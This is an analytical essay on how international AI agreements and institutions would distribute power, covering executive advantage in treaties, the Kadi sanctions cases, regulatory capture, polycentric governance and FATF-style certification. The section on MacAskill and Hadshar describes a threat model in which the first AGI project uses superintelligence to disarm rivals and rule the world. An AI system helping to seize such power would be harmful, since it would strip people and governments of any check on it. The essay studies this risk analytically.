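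Initiative is control of the agenda. Ministers choose which subjects to negotiate and when, and a parliament usually sees the agreement only after it has been negotiated. Institutions are the procedures for deciding. They change in the government's favour because a parliament that can amend a domestic bill clause by clause often has to accept or reject a treaty whole. Rejecting it may also offend the other countries that signed.

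Governments also gain information. Only the negotiators know what their partners would have accepted, so it is hard to contradict a minister who says a better deal was impossible. Finally, agreements help governments justify unpopular policies, which Moravcsik discusses under "ideas". A government can defend such a policy as an international duty or a condition of cooperation, even if it asked for the policy itself.

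AI agreements are especially likely to give national executives information that legislatures lack. Reports of serious incidents will often contain military or commercial secrets, and an incident channel would deliver those reports to a few officials. The officials could then tell legislators that foreign developments required new powers, without showing them the evidence. The US-China dialogue began with talks between officials and a meeting of presidents, with no treaty for the US Senate to vote on.

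### The UN terrorist lists and the Kadi judgments

The United Nations' sanctions against al-Qaeda are an extreme example of this. From 1999 the Security Council required all states to freeze the assets of people and organisations on a list, which at first covered the Taliban and later al-Qaeda. A committee of the Council's 15 members kept the list. Any government could propose a name, often based on secret intelligence, and the committee added it if no member objected within a short period, at first 48 hours.

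In October 2001 the committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the European Union froze his funds within days. Nobody had given him a hearing or shown him the evidence. Executives held all four of Moravcsik's resources. They chose the names, acted through a committee that needed no parliament's consent, kept the evidence to themselves, and could tell critics at home that the UN Charter left them no choice.

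Kadi sued the Union. In 2005 a lower EU court ruled that it could not review a measure that only carried out a Security Council decision, except for compliance with the most fundamental norms of international law. The European Court of Justice overturned that ruling in 2008. It held that any EU law must respect the Union's fundamental rights, including a law that implements a UN decision, though it did not judge the UN resolution. It found that the freeze had violated Kadi's rights to be heard, to effective judicial review and to property.

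Kadi's money stayed frozen after this victory. The European Commission sent him a summary of the UN committee's reasons and kept him on the EU's list. He won a second court case in 2010, and the UN removed him from its list in 2012. In its final judgment in 2013, the Court of Justice found that none of the reasons justified the freeze, because each was too vague or unsupported by evidence.

The litigation also helped change the UN's procedure. In 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal. Since 2011 the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless the whole committee agrees to overrule it or a member refers the case to the Council. Courts can therefore restrain executives who act through an international body. But Kadi's assets stayed frozen for about 11 years, and he needed a court confident enough to defy a Security Council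 obligation, which is a kind of court that people in many countries don't have.

An AI agency could create the same problem if it kept a list of companies or researchers barred from buying advanced chips. Governments would probably base some entries on intelligence they refused to disclose. A right to see the main evidence and appeal to an independent body would be much easier to include at the start than to win through a decade of lawsuits.

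### Why international rules can strengthen democracy

Moravcsik, Robert Keohane and Stephen Macedo argued in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009) that multilateral rules can improve democracy at home. They see democracy as requiring not just control by the current majority but also protection against powerful special interests, respect for the rights of individuals and minorities, and well-informed public debate.

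International rules can help with each of these. Trade agreements make it harder for a protected industry to win favours that cost every consumer a little. Human rights treaties give minorities somewhere to appeal when their own government mistreats them. International scientific panels give citizens evidence produced outside their own government.

The executive's advantage can therefore help or harm citizens. Most citizens may gain when a government uses a treaty to resist a lobby that has captured a parliamentary committee, but they lose a protection when it uses one to avoid giving someone a hearing, as in Kadi's case. Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik do not claim that every international organisation improves democracy, and they compare international rules with how democracies work in practice, including the influence of lobbies.

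This comparison matters for AI because frontier companies have money and expertise that few legislators can match. A binding agreement might help a government hold firm against a company that threatened to move abroad. The UN's scientific panel also gives members of parliament an assessment of AI risks that comes from neither their own ministers nor AI companies. But none of these benefits requires keeping parliaments uninformed during negotiations. In Denmark, ministers must obtain a mandate from a parliamentary committee before important EU negotiations, and governments could accept the same requirement before they negotiate over AI.

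### Compliance costs and established companies

Rules can also make large companies more competitive, even when they are meant to restrain them, because compliance takes up a larger share of a smaller company's budget. Suppose that meeting an international AI standard costs every developer $20 million a year for testing, security and lawyers. That is 0.2 per cent of a $10 billion budget, but 20 per cent of a $100 million one.

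In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied how the EU's main privacy law, which took effect in 2018, changed websites' use of outside technology companies for services such as advertising and measurement. A week after the law took effect, websites used 15 per cent fewer of these suppliers, and the market was 17 per cent more concentrated. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones such as Google. The study shows that a rule can favour large companies without naming them, though web advertising is a very different business from training frontier AI.

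A licence gives established companies a further advantage, because newcomers can't enter the market without permission. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation for this reason. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate in 2023 to license the most capable models, critics suspected him of trying to keep competitors out. His motives are hard to establish, because someone who sincerely believed AI was dangerous would have made much the same request. International bodies have sometimes served companies instead of their stated purpose, but a rule can protect large companies even if the regulator is independent of them.

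Supporters of regulation reply that thresholds can exempt small developers. Belfield would apply the strictest scrutiny only to models trained with more than about 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and would raise that threshold over time. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, a fifth of the initial threshold. Belfield points out that no academic group or start-up could raise the money to train a model above the threshold, and that compliance would be a small part of the cost of such a project.

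This is a good answer for developers who intend to stay small, but it does much less for a company that wants to overtake the leaders, since that company must cross the threshold to do so. If the rules then require it only to pay for tests, they will seldom stop it, because chips and electricity cost far more. A regulator's power to delay or refuse a training run matters more. A challenger that depends on investors' money could run out of it during a six-month wait, which may be only an inconvenience for a company with large profits from other products. Belfield expects that a duty to notify the government will eventually become a requirement to get advance approval for some runs.

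Security requirements could favour companies from powerful countries, as well as rich companies. Belfield cites a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND for how well a developer protects its models from theft. At the highest levels, where the thief might be a foreign state, companies may need help from their own country's intelligence and security agencies. An American or Chinese developer could probably get that help, but a start-up in a small country with as much money and equally careful engineers might still fail to meet the requirements because its government had no such agency.

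## The view that mutual limits prevent any one actor from dominating

An agreement that favours strong states and large companies may still spread power if the alternative is a race that one of them wins outright. Advocates of mutual limits fear that the first developer of AGI would gain a lead that nobody could close, so they may prefer even a lopsided treaty to none.

### How the first AGI project could become a world government

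Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar, describes how such a race might end. The paper assumes that developers can align AI, or make it pursue the goals they choose. The first project to build AGI would then have to choose those goals. It would probably write a constitution for the system, but somebody would have to interpret it where it is unclear and decide when to change it. The obvious candidate is the project's own governing board, which would then have ultimate control over its AI systems and any systems they built later.

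If AGI sets off a large enough "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research, the project could have superintelligence well before anyone else. MacAskill and Hadshar think the project might then automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and stop rivals from catching up. It would share power, for instance by publishing its models, only if it chose to. In practice it would be a world government, even without a treaty establishing one.

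The scenario in which a single actor wins is speculative, and its likelihood is disputed. A private company seems the least likely to get that far, because its own government has much more force and could take it over. No higher authority could take over a government's project, but other countries might threaten war or withhold chipmaking parts until that government shared its models.

MacAskill and Hadshar think a project that ended up governing the world would be safest if several governments led it, because the others could resist if one became authoritarian. The members would be democracies with fixed, weighted votes. Basing votes on population would let a country take control by increasing its number of citizens, perhaps including digital ones, while giving each country one vote would make a country of 3.4 million people count for as much as the United States, with about 340 million.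 Non-member countries would receive major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

The arrangement would expire after a set number of years, and members would have to renegotiate it. But an expiry date gives less protection here than in an ordinary treaty, because whoever controlled a superintelligence when the date arrived could ignore it.

MacAskill and Hadshar hold these conclusions weakly. They argue only that the risk of an accidental world government makes such features more desirable, and they leave open whether the features are best overall. The note is more of a work in progress than Forethought's usual publications, and they don't currently plan to continue this line of research.

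### Restraint without a ruler

Supporters of limits can accept this account of the danger and still prefer that nobody build the system. They then have to explain how states could restrain one another without a ruler above them. The political scientist Daniel Deudney has a theory of how they could. Scholars of international relations usually contrast anarchy, where no authority stands above the states, with hierarchy, where some states obey others. Deudney adds "negarchy", in which order comes from mutual restraints.

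Deudney's *The Philadelphian system* (1995) uses the American Union from 1787 to 1861 as an example. The Union was not a full state, because it had no monopoly on legitimate force, but its members had too little autonomy to count as separate countries. It lasted more than 70 years before ending in civil war. In *Bounding Power*, Deudney argues that modern technology makes a mutually restraining world government necessary for security, and that political liberty cannot survive without new kinds of global union. Caplan saw separate countries as liberty's main protection, so the two disagree about which danger is greater. Inoguchi (2008) objected in a review of the book that Deudney does not explain how the world could reach such a union without the violence and hierarchy it is supposed to prevent.

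A limit between two states is a much smaller step. Suppose states A and B are equally advanced in AI, and each can either keep to a limit or race ahead. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for each state, with A's score first.

| | B keeps the limit | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A scores one point more by racing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get under the limit.

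Verification can change this. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating state with probability *d*, early enough for the other state to resume its own programme. A state that cheats undetected scores 4, while one that is caught ends up in the ordinary race and scores 1. The average score from cheating is 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*, which is less than the 3 from mutual compliance whenever *d* is above one third. The inspectors only have to report what they find, because each state enforces the limit through its own ability to resume its programme. Both states are therefore more secure without having to obey anyone.

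Inspectors have to be much better at detecting cheating if the prize is larger. If winning alone were worth 100 instead of 4, as it might be for a state that expected to rule the world, the average score from cheating would be 100 − 99*d*, where *d* is the chance of detection, and *d* would have to exceed about 98 per cent to deter cheating. The belief that the race has one all-powerful winner therefore makes a limit more valuable but much harder to keep. A state that shared MIRI's view of superintelligence would see no prize in winning and would need little inspection.

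Deudney and Ikenberry (1999), in *The nature and sources of liberal international order*, call the practice of states tying one another down "co-binding". NATO is their main example. Besides opposing the Soviet Union, it tied the United States to Europe and let West Germany rearm without frightening its neighbours, because the allies planned their forces together under shared commands. The European Coal and Steel Community put its members' coal and steel industries, which they would have needed for another war, under joint control. This community is the closer precedent for an agreement on compute, but it was more than a pact between equals, because its central High Authority could issue binding decisions.

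These examples offer limited reassurance about the United States and China. Deudney and Ikenberry argue that liberal democracies are especially good at co-binding because their governments are already restrained at home. A better precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union, with no agency above them, gave up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles and inspected each other's sites. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating.

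Co-binding could also affect the balance of power within each country. Deudney and Ikenberry think it reduces the need for a strong, autonomous state, presumably because a government with less to fear from abroad has less reason to mobilise its society. By Moravcsik's argument, an agreement could instead strengthen the state, since the officials who run it control information about it. An AI limit might make it harder for governments to justify secrecy by citing foreign threats, but they might cite the agreement instead.

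### Why a leading state might limit itself

Two equal rivals have an obvious reason to accept a limit, but a state that is ahead has to give up part of its lead. Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2000) examines why the winners of major wars have sometimes accepted limits on their own power. A winner can dominate the other states, abandon them, or build institutions that restrain everyone, including itself. Weaker states are more willing to join an order if they expect their losses to be limited and temporary. The leader gives up some short-term gains for an order that may outlast its advantage.

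The United States chose to work through international institutions between 1944 and 1951, when it led the creation of the United Nations, NATO and the Bretton Woods financial bodies. Ikenberry acknowledges that it also tried to bind other states to these institutions while keeping itself as free as possible. A single treaty can therefore both restrain a leading state and prolong its lead. This is much of what critics of the nuclear bargain object to.

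In *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001), Schweller doubted that such institutions limit a dominant state. Recent American policy strengthens this objection. In a February 2026 interview, Maben's *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, Ikenberry said that Washington was trying to undermine the order it had led for 80 years and that a collapse had become more likely. He still thought the institutions were very hard to destroy, since the United States cannot formally leave NATO without an act of Congress, but he expected mistrust to outlast President Trump because other countries now know that Americans could elect a similar president again. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (2026), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, predicts overlapping regional orders with weakened universal institutions at their centre.

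Ikenberry's bargain also works best when the leading state expects to need other states later. A country with superintelligence might not need anyone's cooperation and might have no reason to expect its advantage to fade. If so, the leading state would have to bind itself before its lead became decisive, while it still feared that someone else might win.

### Limiting a technology and building it together

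A joint AGI project builds the technology that everyone fears and then tries to share control of it, whereas a limit is meant to stop anyone from building it. The difference matters most when cooperation fails. If a limit breaks down, its members return to the race with their own chips and researchers, but if a joint project breaks down after building AGI, whichever partner holds the models and data centres may be able to dominate the rest.

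The main proposal in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is a joint development project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The United States would run the project day to day, and other members would have real influence over a small number of decisions. This makes the plan easier for Washington to accept, but how far it spreads power depends on which decisions the other members can influence. Influence over the AI's goals and military uses would give them far more power than influence over prices.

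Other proposals in the series come closer to mutual limits. One would restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI's ability to do AI research, and would encourage helpful ones such as forecasting. MacAskill and Hadshar expect a lead to become decisive once AI can do AI research. States could keep most of the economic benefits of AI under this proposal, so they would have less reason to race, but Forethought is unsure whether developers can separate the dangerous capabilities from the helpful ones.

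Another idea, which Forethought attributes to MacAskill, is an international convention that would begin when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds. The United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties for what came next. A month is very short, given that the San Francisco conference of 1945 needed two months to finish the UN Charter even though it started from a draft the great powers had prepared. An American pause would also give Chinese developers a month to catch up unless they paused too.

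### The calls at the UN General Assembly

Leaders of smaller powers asked for something similar on 21 September 2026. Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories called for mandatory testing before companies deploy a model, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. MacAskill's convention would have a similar trigger, but the US government would issue the invitations.

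The statement does not set a limit on training or commit its signatories to one. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) noted that the United States and China were not among the signatories. Without those two countries, the signatories cannot restrain the leading developers directly. They have some leverage because they include the Netherlands, home of ASML, whose machines chipmakers need to make the most advanced chips.

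António Guterres used his last address to the Assembly, on 22 September, to urge leaders to regulate AI (Slodkowski, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, 2026). He counted runaway AI among the world's existential threats, according to ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026). He also called for "responsible pacing" of the technology, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. On 23 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

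Aguirre wanted all governments to go further immediately by licensing AI companies, halting the development of self-improving AI, and barring from their markets any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements. They could do this through national laws, without a new international body. The European Union's market is large enough for the threat of exclusion to matter, but a small country might lose more from excluding a company than the company would.

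Guterres made his best-known claim about power two months earlier, at WAICO's launch in Shanghai. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said, according to Xinhua. UN News' *Guterres* (2026) quotes him asking whether AI's transformation of the world "will concentrate power or expand opportunity". A seat lets a country object in public and hear what others propose, but may give it very little power if a few states can decide without its vote.

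### The objections to a coalition of democracies

MacAskill and Hadshar would exclude most nations from the project itself. They think the United States would never give up enough power for a global democracy, and that pressing for one might lead it to go ahead alone. They also think the gain from including everyone would be small, because moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more.

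This way of counting makes some sense if the aim is to include a variety of moral views, the benefit MacAskill and Hadshar have in mind, since extra people may add fewer and fewer new views. It works much less well if the aim is to protect people from their rulers. The second step would give a voice to more than seven billion people, each with as much to lose as anyone in the coalition. MacAskill and Hadshar add that future people, animals and digital minds would have no vote under either system. That may reduce the difference between the two, but it is no reason to exclude people who could vote now.

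In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strongman or by the armed forces. In the countries most likely to join an international AI project, the figure was 31 per cent. If those answers predict how people would use their influence, a wider membership might make authoritarian rule more likely. But 31 per cent is still nearly a third, and a coalition whose members could all turn authoritarian would also need safeguards against its own member governments.

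MacAskill and Hadshar concede another objection, that a coalition may be harder to resist than a single state. A group of governments would have more military power, could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer adversaries outside. If, to use invented figures, one state's project had a 20 per cent chance of dominating the world and a 50 per cent chance of becoming autocratic if it did, the risk of a global autocracy would be 10 per cent. A coalition with a 30 per cent chance of dominating and a 20 per cent chance of becoming autocratic if it did would reduce that risk to 6 per cent. A citizen of an excluded country would still have reason to object, because the chance of living under a foreign power would rise from 20 to 30 per cent.

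MacAskill and Hadshar propose sharing the benefits with countries outside the project and promising to respect their sovereignty. They recognise that frightened countries might otherwise steal the models, cut corners on safety or attack the project. But a promise is hard to trust when the project making it will soon be too strong to resist, and China would probably be among the countries asked to trust it. Under a verified limit that included China, China would keep the means to respond if the other side cheated.

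## The view that many overlapping authorities spread power best

A treaty between the United States and China might stop either from dominating the other, but most countries would have little say in it. Defenders of polycentric governance would rather divide AI policy among national regulators, regional organisations, courts, standards bodies and treaties, and let several of them cover the same issue. They value this overlap, though it can look wasteful, because people who get no help from one authority can try another, and a company that captures one regulator still has to deal with the rest.

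### From city government to a general theory

The theory grew out of a dispute about American cities. Reformers in the 1950s complained that metropolitan areas such as Los Angeles had too many overlapping cities, counties and special districts, and wanted to merge them into one government. In 1961, Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren argued in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* that this arrangement looked disorderly but might work as a system. That depended on whether the authorities competed, made contracts with one another and had ways to settle their conflicts, which one could learn only by studying the particular case. For the same reason, Michael McGinnis, a later scholar of the theory, would not make an orderly outcome part of the definition of polycentricity.

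Much of the 1961 argument is about scale. A playground matters to one neighbourhood and smog to a whole region, so ideally each would have an authority that covers everyone affected and nobody else. An authority can be too small, as when a city discharges its sewage downstream and the people who suffer have no vote on it. It can also be too large, as when a city of three million decides on a playground that most of its voters will never use.

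Small authorities can still buy services from large ones. Lakewood, founded in 1954, contracted with Los Angeles County for most city services, including police patrols at a fixed price per car. It could also hire someone else or do the work itself. Similarly, a small country could pay another country's institute to test AI models and still decide which ones to allow.

Ostrom and colleagues also described cases that went less well. Pasadena could not control its own smog, so the job passed to county districts and then increasingly to the state of California. Los Angeles built the region's first big aqueduct and made neighbouring areas join the city to get the water. Legal independence was of little use to a town with no other source of water, and a country that depends on one supplier of AI chips may be in a similar position.

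Eleven years later, in *Polycentricity* (1972), Vincent Ostrom conceded that the earlier article had seriously neglected the shared rules that hold such a system together. He also thought that metropolitan government could stay polycentric only as long as no single group came to dominate all of its decision-making structures. A world with 50 AI regulators would not meet this condition if one government controlled the chips, data centres and expertise that all 50 needed.

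### What makes shared management work

Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife and collaborator, spent decades testing these ideas and shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics. Her teams compared police forces in American cities and never found a large central department that outperformed small ones serving similar neighbourhoods. But crime laboratories and radio communications were more efficient when a few providers served many forces. AI regulators might likewise share a few expensive testing laboratories while making their own decisions.

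Ostrom's best-known work is about common-pool resources, such as fisheries and aquifers. It is hard to keep people from using these resources, and nobody else can have what one user takes. The standard theory predicted that users would ruin such a resource unless a government took control of it or divided it into private property. Ostrom found many groups that had managed these resources for generations without either.

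The lasting arrangements had several features in common. Everyone knew who could use the resource and where its boundaries were. The rules suited local conditions, and most people bound by them could help change them. The monitors were users themselves or answered to the users. A first offence brought a small penalty, and repeated offences brought larger ones. Users could settle disputes quickly and cheaply, and the government recognised their right to make rules. When the resource was part of a larger system, small organisations worked inside bigger ones.

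Local monitoring seems to matter a great deal. Elinor Ostrom's *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009) cites a study of 178 groups of forest users in 12 countries, which found that regular monitoring by the group did more for the forest than the group's social ties, dependence on the forest or formal organisation.

Distant enforcement can even make things worse. In *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (2000), Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis had Colombian villagers play a game about harvesting from a shared forest. Players in five villages could talk between rounds, while in five others the experimenters set the ideal limit and gave each player a 1 in 16 chance of an inspection. Players took more under this weakly enforced limit than when they could talk. An AI treaty with rare inspections might have a similar effect if governments stopped feeling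 responsible for restraint and started calculating the odds of being caught.

### How Los Angeles saved an aquifer

The West Basin, an aquifer beside the Pacific in Los Angeles County, was the case that shaped Elinor Ostrom's thinking. Blomquist and Ostrom (1985) use it in *Institutional Capacity and the Resolution of a Commons Dilemma* to show how users can rescue a resource without a solution imposed from above. By the 1940s, cities, water companies and factories were pumping so much that seawater had begun to flow in. A user who pumped less paid the full cost of finding other water, while everyone shared the benefit.

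In 1945 some of the large pumpers sued the others, and a year later the users formed an association. The court asked state engineers to find out how much water the basin could safely yield and who was taking it, information that no user had alone. The engineers recommended cutting pumping by about two thirds. The users thought this was far too expensive and negotiated a smaller cut. It would take effect only once enough of them had signed, so no user had to cut back without knowing that others would too.

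The court made the settlement binding in 1961. The city of Hawthorne, which had refused to sign, appealed and lost. An official called the watermaster reported each user's pumping every year, so cheating was easy to spot. The users also helped create a public district that taxed pumping and spent the money refilling the basin. Withdrawals fell by 30 per cent in about two decades, according to Nordman, and in 2019 they were still within the safe yield the engineers had set in 1952.

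Blomquist and Ostrom see this mixture of private and public action as a promising "middle ground". The pumpers designed the solution, but they relied on public institutions to investigate, bind holdouts and collect the tax. No court could bind the United States or China as California's court bound Hawthorne. The pumpers could also replace some of the groundwater they gave up with water from the Colorado River, while a company that stops developing frontier AI may have nothing comparable to sell.

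Researchers have begun to apply Elinor Ostrom's work to AI in *From Firms to Computation* (2025) and *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a taxonomy of collective governance. Chips are scarce, like water in an aquifer, so one user's gain can be another's loss. But copying a model leaves the original intact, and protection from an AI catastrophe, like a stable climate, benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to pay for it.

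### The lesson from climate policy

Elinor Ostrom's climate paper is therefore more relevant to AI. She argued that governments should not wait for a global agreement, because smaller efforts also bring local benefits. A city that cuts pollution gets cleaner air even if no other city does, and other places can learn from its mistakes. AI rules often bring local benefits too. A country that requires hospitals to test their diagnostic software protects its own patients, whatever its neighbours do.

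Ostrom also showed how one badly designed rule in a central scheme distorted a market in many countries. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, companies earned tradable credits for reducing emissions in developing countries. Some manufacturers began producing the greenhouse gas HFC-23 just to be paid for destroying it. Buyers spent more than €4.7 billion on these credits, although capturing the gas would have cost about €100 million.

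She did not think local action was enough, because polluting industries can move to places with weaker rules, some governments will let others do the work, and inspectors may be unqualified. She wanted global policies alongside the smaller ones. Relocation is a particular worry for frontier AI, since a developer that can rent a data centre abroad may be able to move much more easily than a chemical factory.

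### An early assessment of centralised AI governance

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) is the most systematic comparison of one AI organisation with many. It predates ChatGPT and all four of today's main AI arrangements. Its six considerations come from the history of other international regimes.

| Consideration | Does it favour centralisation? | Historical example |
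|---|---|---|
| Political power | Yes | Environmental negotiators avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with the World Trade Organization (WTO) |
| Efficiency and participation | Yes | Hundreds of separate environmental treaties made it expensive for poorer countries to take part |
| Slowness and brittleness | No | A 1947 tariff deal among 19 countries took 8 months; the round that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 |
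| Breadth against depth | No | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote |
| Forum shopping | It depends on the design | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property between organisations until they got the rules they wanted |
| Policy coordination | It depends on the design | Separate trade agreements grew together into the WTO, but this took decades |

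A strong central body therefore has advantages, but Cihon and colleagues warn that locking in a poorly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". Governments rarely replace an existing organisation, and a weak one can block better efforts simply because it is already there. Its failure might also discredit the next proposal. Cihon and colleagues suggest expiry dates, regular renegotiation and modules that members can add later, which make early mistakes easier to correct.

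Whether having many bodies spreads political power is less clear than the table suggests. Lobbyists may find that capturing one central body costs less than capturing several. But a system with many bodies favours whoever can afford to send experts to all of them, which is easier for a large technology company than for a charity or a small country's foreign ministry.

Political scientists call a set of three or more overlapping regimes on one subject a regime complex. AI now has one, made up of the Council of Europe convention, the UN bodies, WAICO and the US-China dialogue. This lets states forum shop, which means choosing, leaving or creating a venue to get a better result. When Canada and France proposed an international AI panel in 2018, the United States blocked it at the G7 and the talks moved to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. China has since helped create WAICO,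 where it has far more influence than it would in the Council of Europe's convention.

Weak states sometimes gain from changing the venue too. Campaigners and friendly governments took negotiations on a landmine ban out of a slow UN forum and produced the Ottawa Treaty of 1997. Still, Cihon and colleagues note that the United States led most of the successful changes of venue. Any state can in principle choose among many venues, but the choice most benefits a state whose departure would ruin the forum it leaves.

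### Networks, certificates and resilience

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, Brookings, 2025) defends the present patchwork as the best fit for a fast-changing technology. The paper proposes expanding it into a "network of networks" modelled on the internet, where data can take another route if one connection fails. If one AI forum stalls, others can carry on, and governments can compare the results. The paper also calls for poorer countries to have better access to the bodies that write technical standards, where industry has a lot of influence.

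The internet also shows how a network can depend on a centre. No organisation governs all of it, but ICANN coordinates the domain name system and was for years linked to the US government. Kerry and colleagues regard ICANN's later independence as evidence that self-organised governance can last, though they admit AI raises much broader political questions than domain names do. They also think limits on military AI must start with the United States and China, so two members matter more than the rest even in their network.

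Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose combining a central standard with national regulators. An international organisation would check each country's oversight of civilian AI and certify the countries that met minimum standards. Each country would supervise its own companies, much as the UN's civil aviation agency audits national aviation authorities rather than airlines. Members would ban imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Belfield's similar plan relies mainly on access to chips, so the import ban adds a second form of pressure.

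If many countries enforced international AI rules by threatening to exclude violators from their markets, they would share the work of regulation, but much of the power would stay with big markets, whose threats carry the most weight. Even if the rules were the same for every country, whoever enforced them in the largest markets would have the most influence over how they were interpreted.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), who expect AI to change society gradually, criticise non-proliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands by limiting who may build or obtain the most capable systems. They think such limits would be hard to enforce as knowledge spread and costs fell. They also think the limits would reduce competition and leave many users dependent on the same few models, so that a flaw in one model could affect all of them.

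They recommend resilience instead, which means preparing society to withstand misuse and accidents. Companies would improve their computer security, laboratories that make DNA to order would screen for dangerous sequences, and governments would collect reports of incidents. Thousands of organisations can do this without a world agency's permission. But these organisations may need very capable AI, and if only a few companies can supply it, resilience will depend on those companies too.

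### When one defector is enough

Many authorities inevitably have uneven standards, which could be fatal if the least careful one can endanger everybody. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett explains when this matters by sorting global public goods according to whose effort determines the result. Limiting climate change depends on the total effort of all countries, so one country's failure weakens the effort without destroying it. Deflecting an asteroid takes only one capable country. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, because the disease can spread again from the last country that has it. Barrett treats restraint, such as not testing nuclear weapons, as a separate category.

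A ban on superintelligence requires countries to refrain from building it, and if a single violation could kill everyone, the ban fails when any one country fails to enforce it. Suppose 20 countries could each build the forbidden system, and each has a 99 per cent chance of preventing it in any given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed in a given year is 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82 per cent, so at least one would fail about once every five or six years. In climate policy, if one average country out of 20 failed, 95 per cent of the effort would remain.

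Overlapping authorities can reduce the risk of missed violations if several of them watch the same developer. If three inspectors each miss a violation 20 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time. The benefit is much smaller if all three rely on the same data from the developer, and it disappears if each watches only its own territory.

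Polycentric governance can also include a global rule. Eradicating smallpox required one worldwide goal, but national health services carried out most of the campaign, and the World Health Organization coordinated them. States could similarly agree on a narrow limit for the most dangerous AI and leave everything else to many authorities. For most harms from AI, such as biased hiring software, one country's bad policy need not ruin another's good one.

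Resilience might limit the damage a defector can do. That is plausible for an AI system that helps criminals break into banks, because banks can improve their defences. It is much less convincing for a system that can defeat every defence, the kind MIRI's researchers fear. People who disagree about whether such a system is possible will therefore disagree about how much central control is necessary, even if they care equally about spreading power.

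### The hidden hierarchy in financial rules

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows that a loose network can control countries that never joined it. The G7 governments created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. It has about 40 members, a small secretariat in Paris and no founding treaty. Its 40 recommendations create no legal obligations, so it has very little formal power.

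The FATF's influence comes from its lists. In June 2000 it named 15 non-member countries and territories as uncooperative, including Russia, the Bahamas and the Pacific island of Nauru. Members told their banks to take special care with customers from these places, which made payments slower and more expensive. The listed governments changed their laws, and by October 2006 the list was empty.

The FATF now has a "black list" for the worst cases and a "grey list" for countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses. Banks around the world check both, and many do more than their governments require because they fear fines or losing access to dollars. Julia Morse calls this market enforcement in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022). *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold for the International Monetary Fund, estimates that grey-listing reduces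 the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its national output.

More than 200 countries and territories have committed to the FATF's recommendations, most of them through regional bodies that also carry out assessments. A small group of members makes the final decisions on the standards and the lists, although the system looks polycentric because dozens of regulators and thousands of banks make their own decisions. A country that rejects the standards risks being cut off from much of the world's banking. Trager and colleagues used the FATF as one of their models, so a certification system for AI could easily acquire the same hierarchy.

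Defenders of polycentric governance can reply that a network that develops a hierarchy fails their own test. In the lasting arrangements Elinor Ostrom studied, most people who had to follow the rules could help change them, and Vincent Ostrom required that nobody dominate the whole system. The reply is fair, but if every network that develops a hierarchy stops counting as polycentric, the theory can never be wrong, and it offers little help to a country that has to live in existing networks.

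A better reply compares the FATF with what might replace it. The United States sometimes uses its control over dollar payments to punish countries on its own. The FATF at least publishes its criteria and decides by consensus among its members. Membership also protects countries less than it once did. Turkey and South Africa each spent more than two years on the grey list while they were members. Russia joined in 2003, three years after appearing on the first list.

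An AI certification body could give every country a part in writing the standards and a right to appeal a refusal. Countries could also recognise more than one certifier, perhaps including one run by WAICO, so that no country depended on a single group's approval. But a country with poor oversight could then apply to the most lenient certifier.

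## Who would hold power over AI without an agreement

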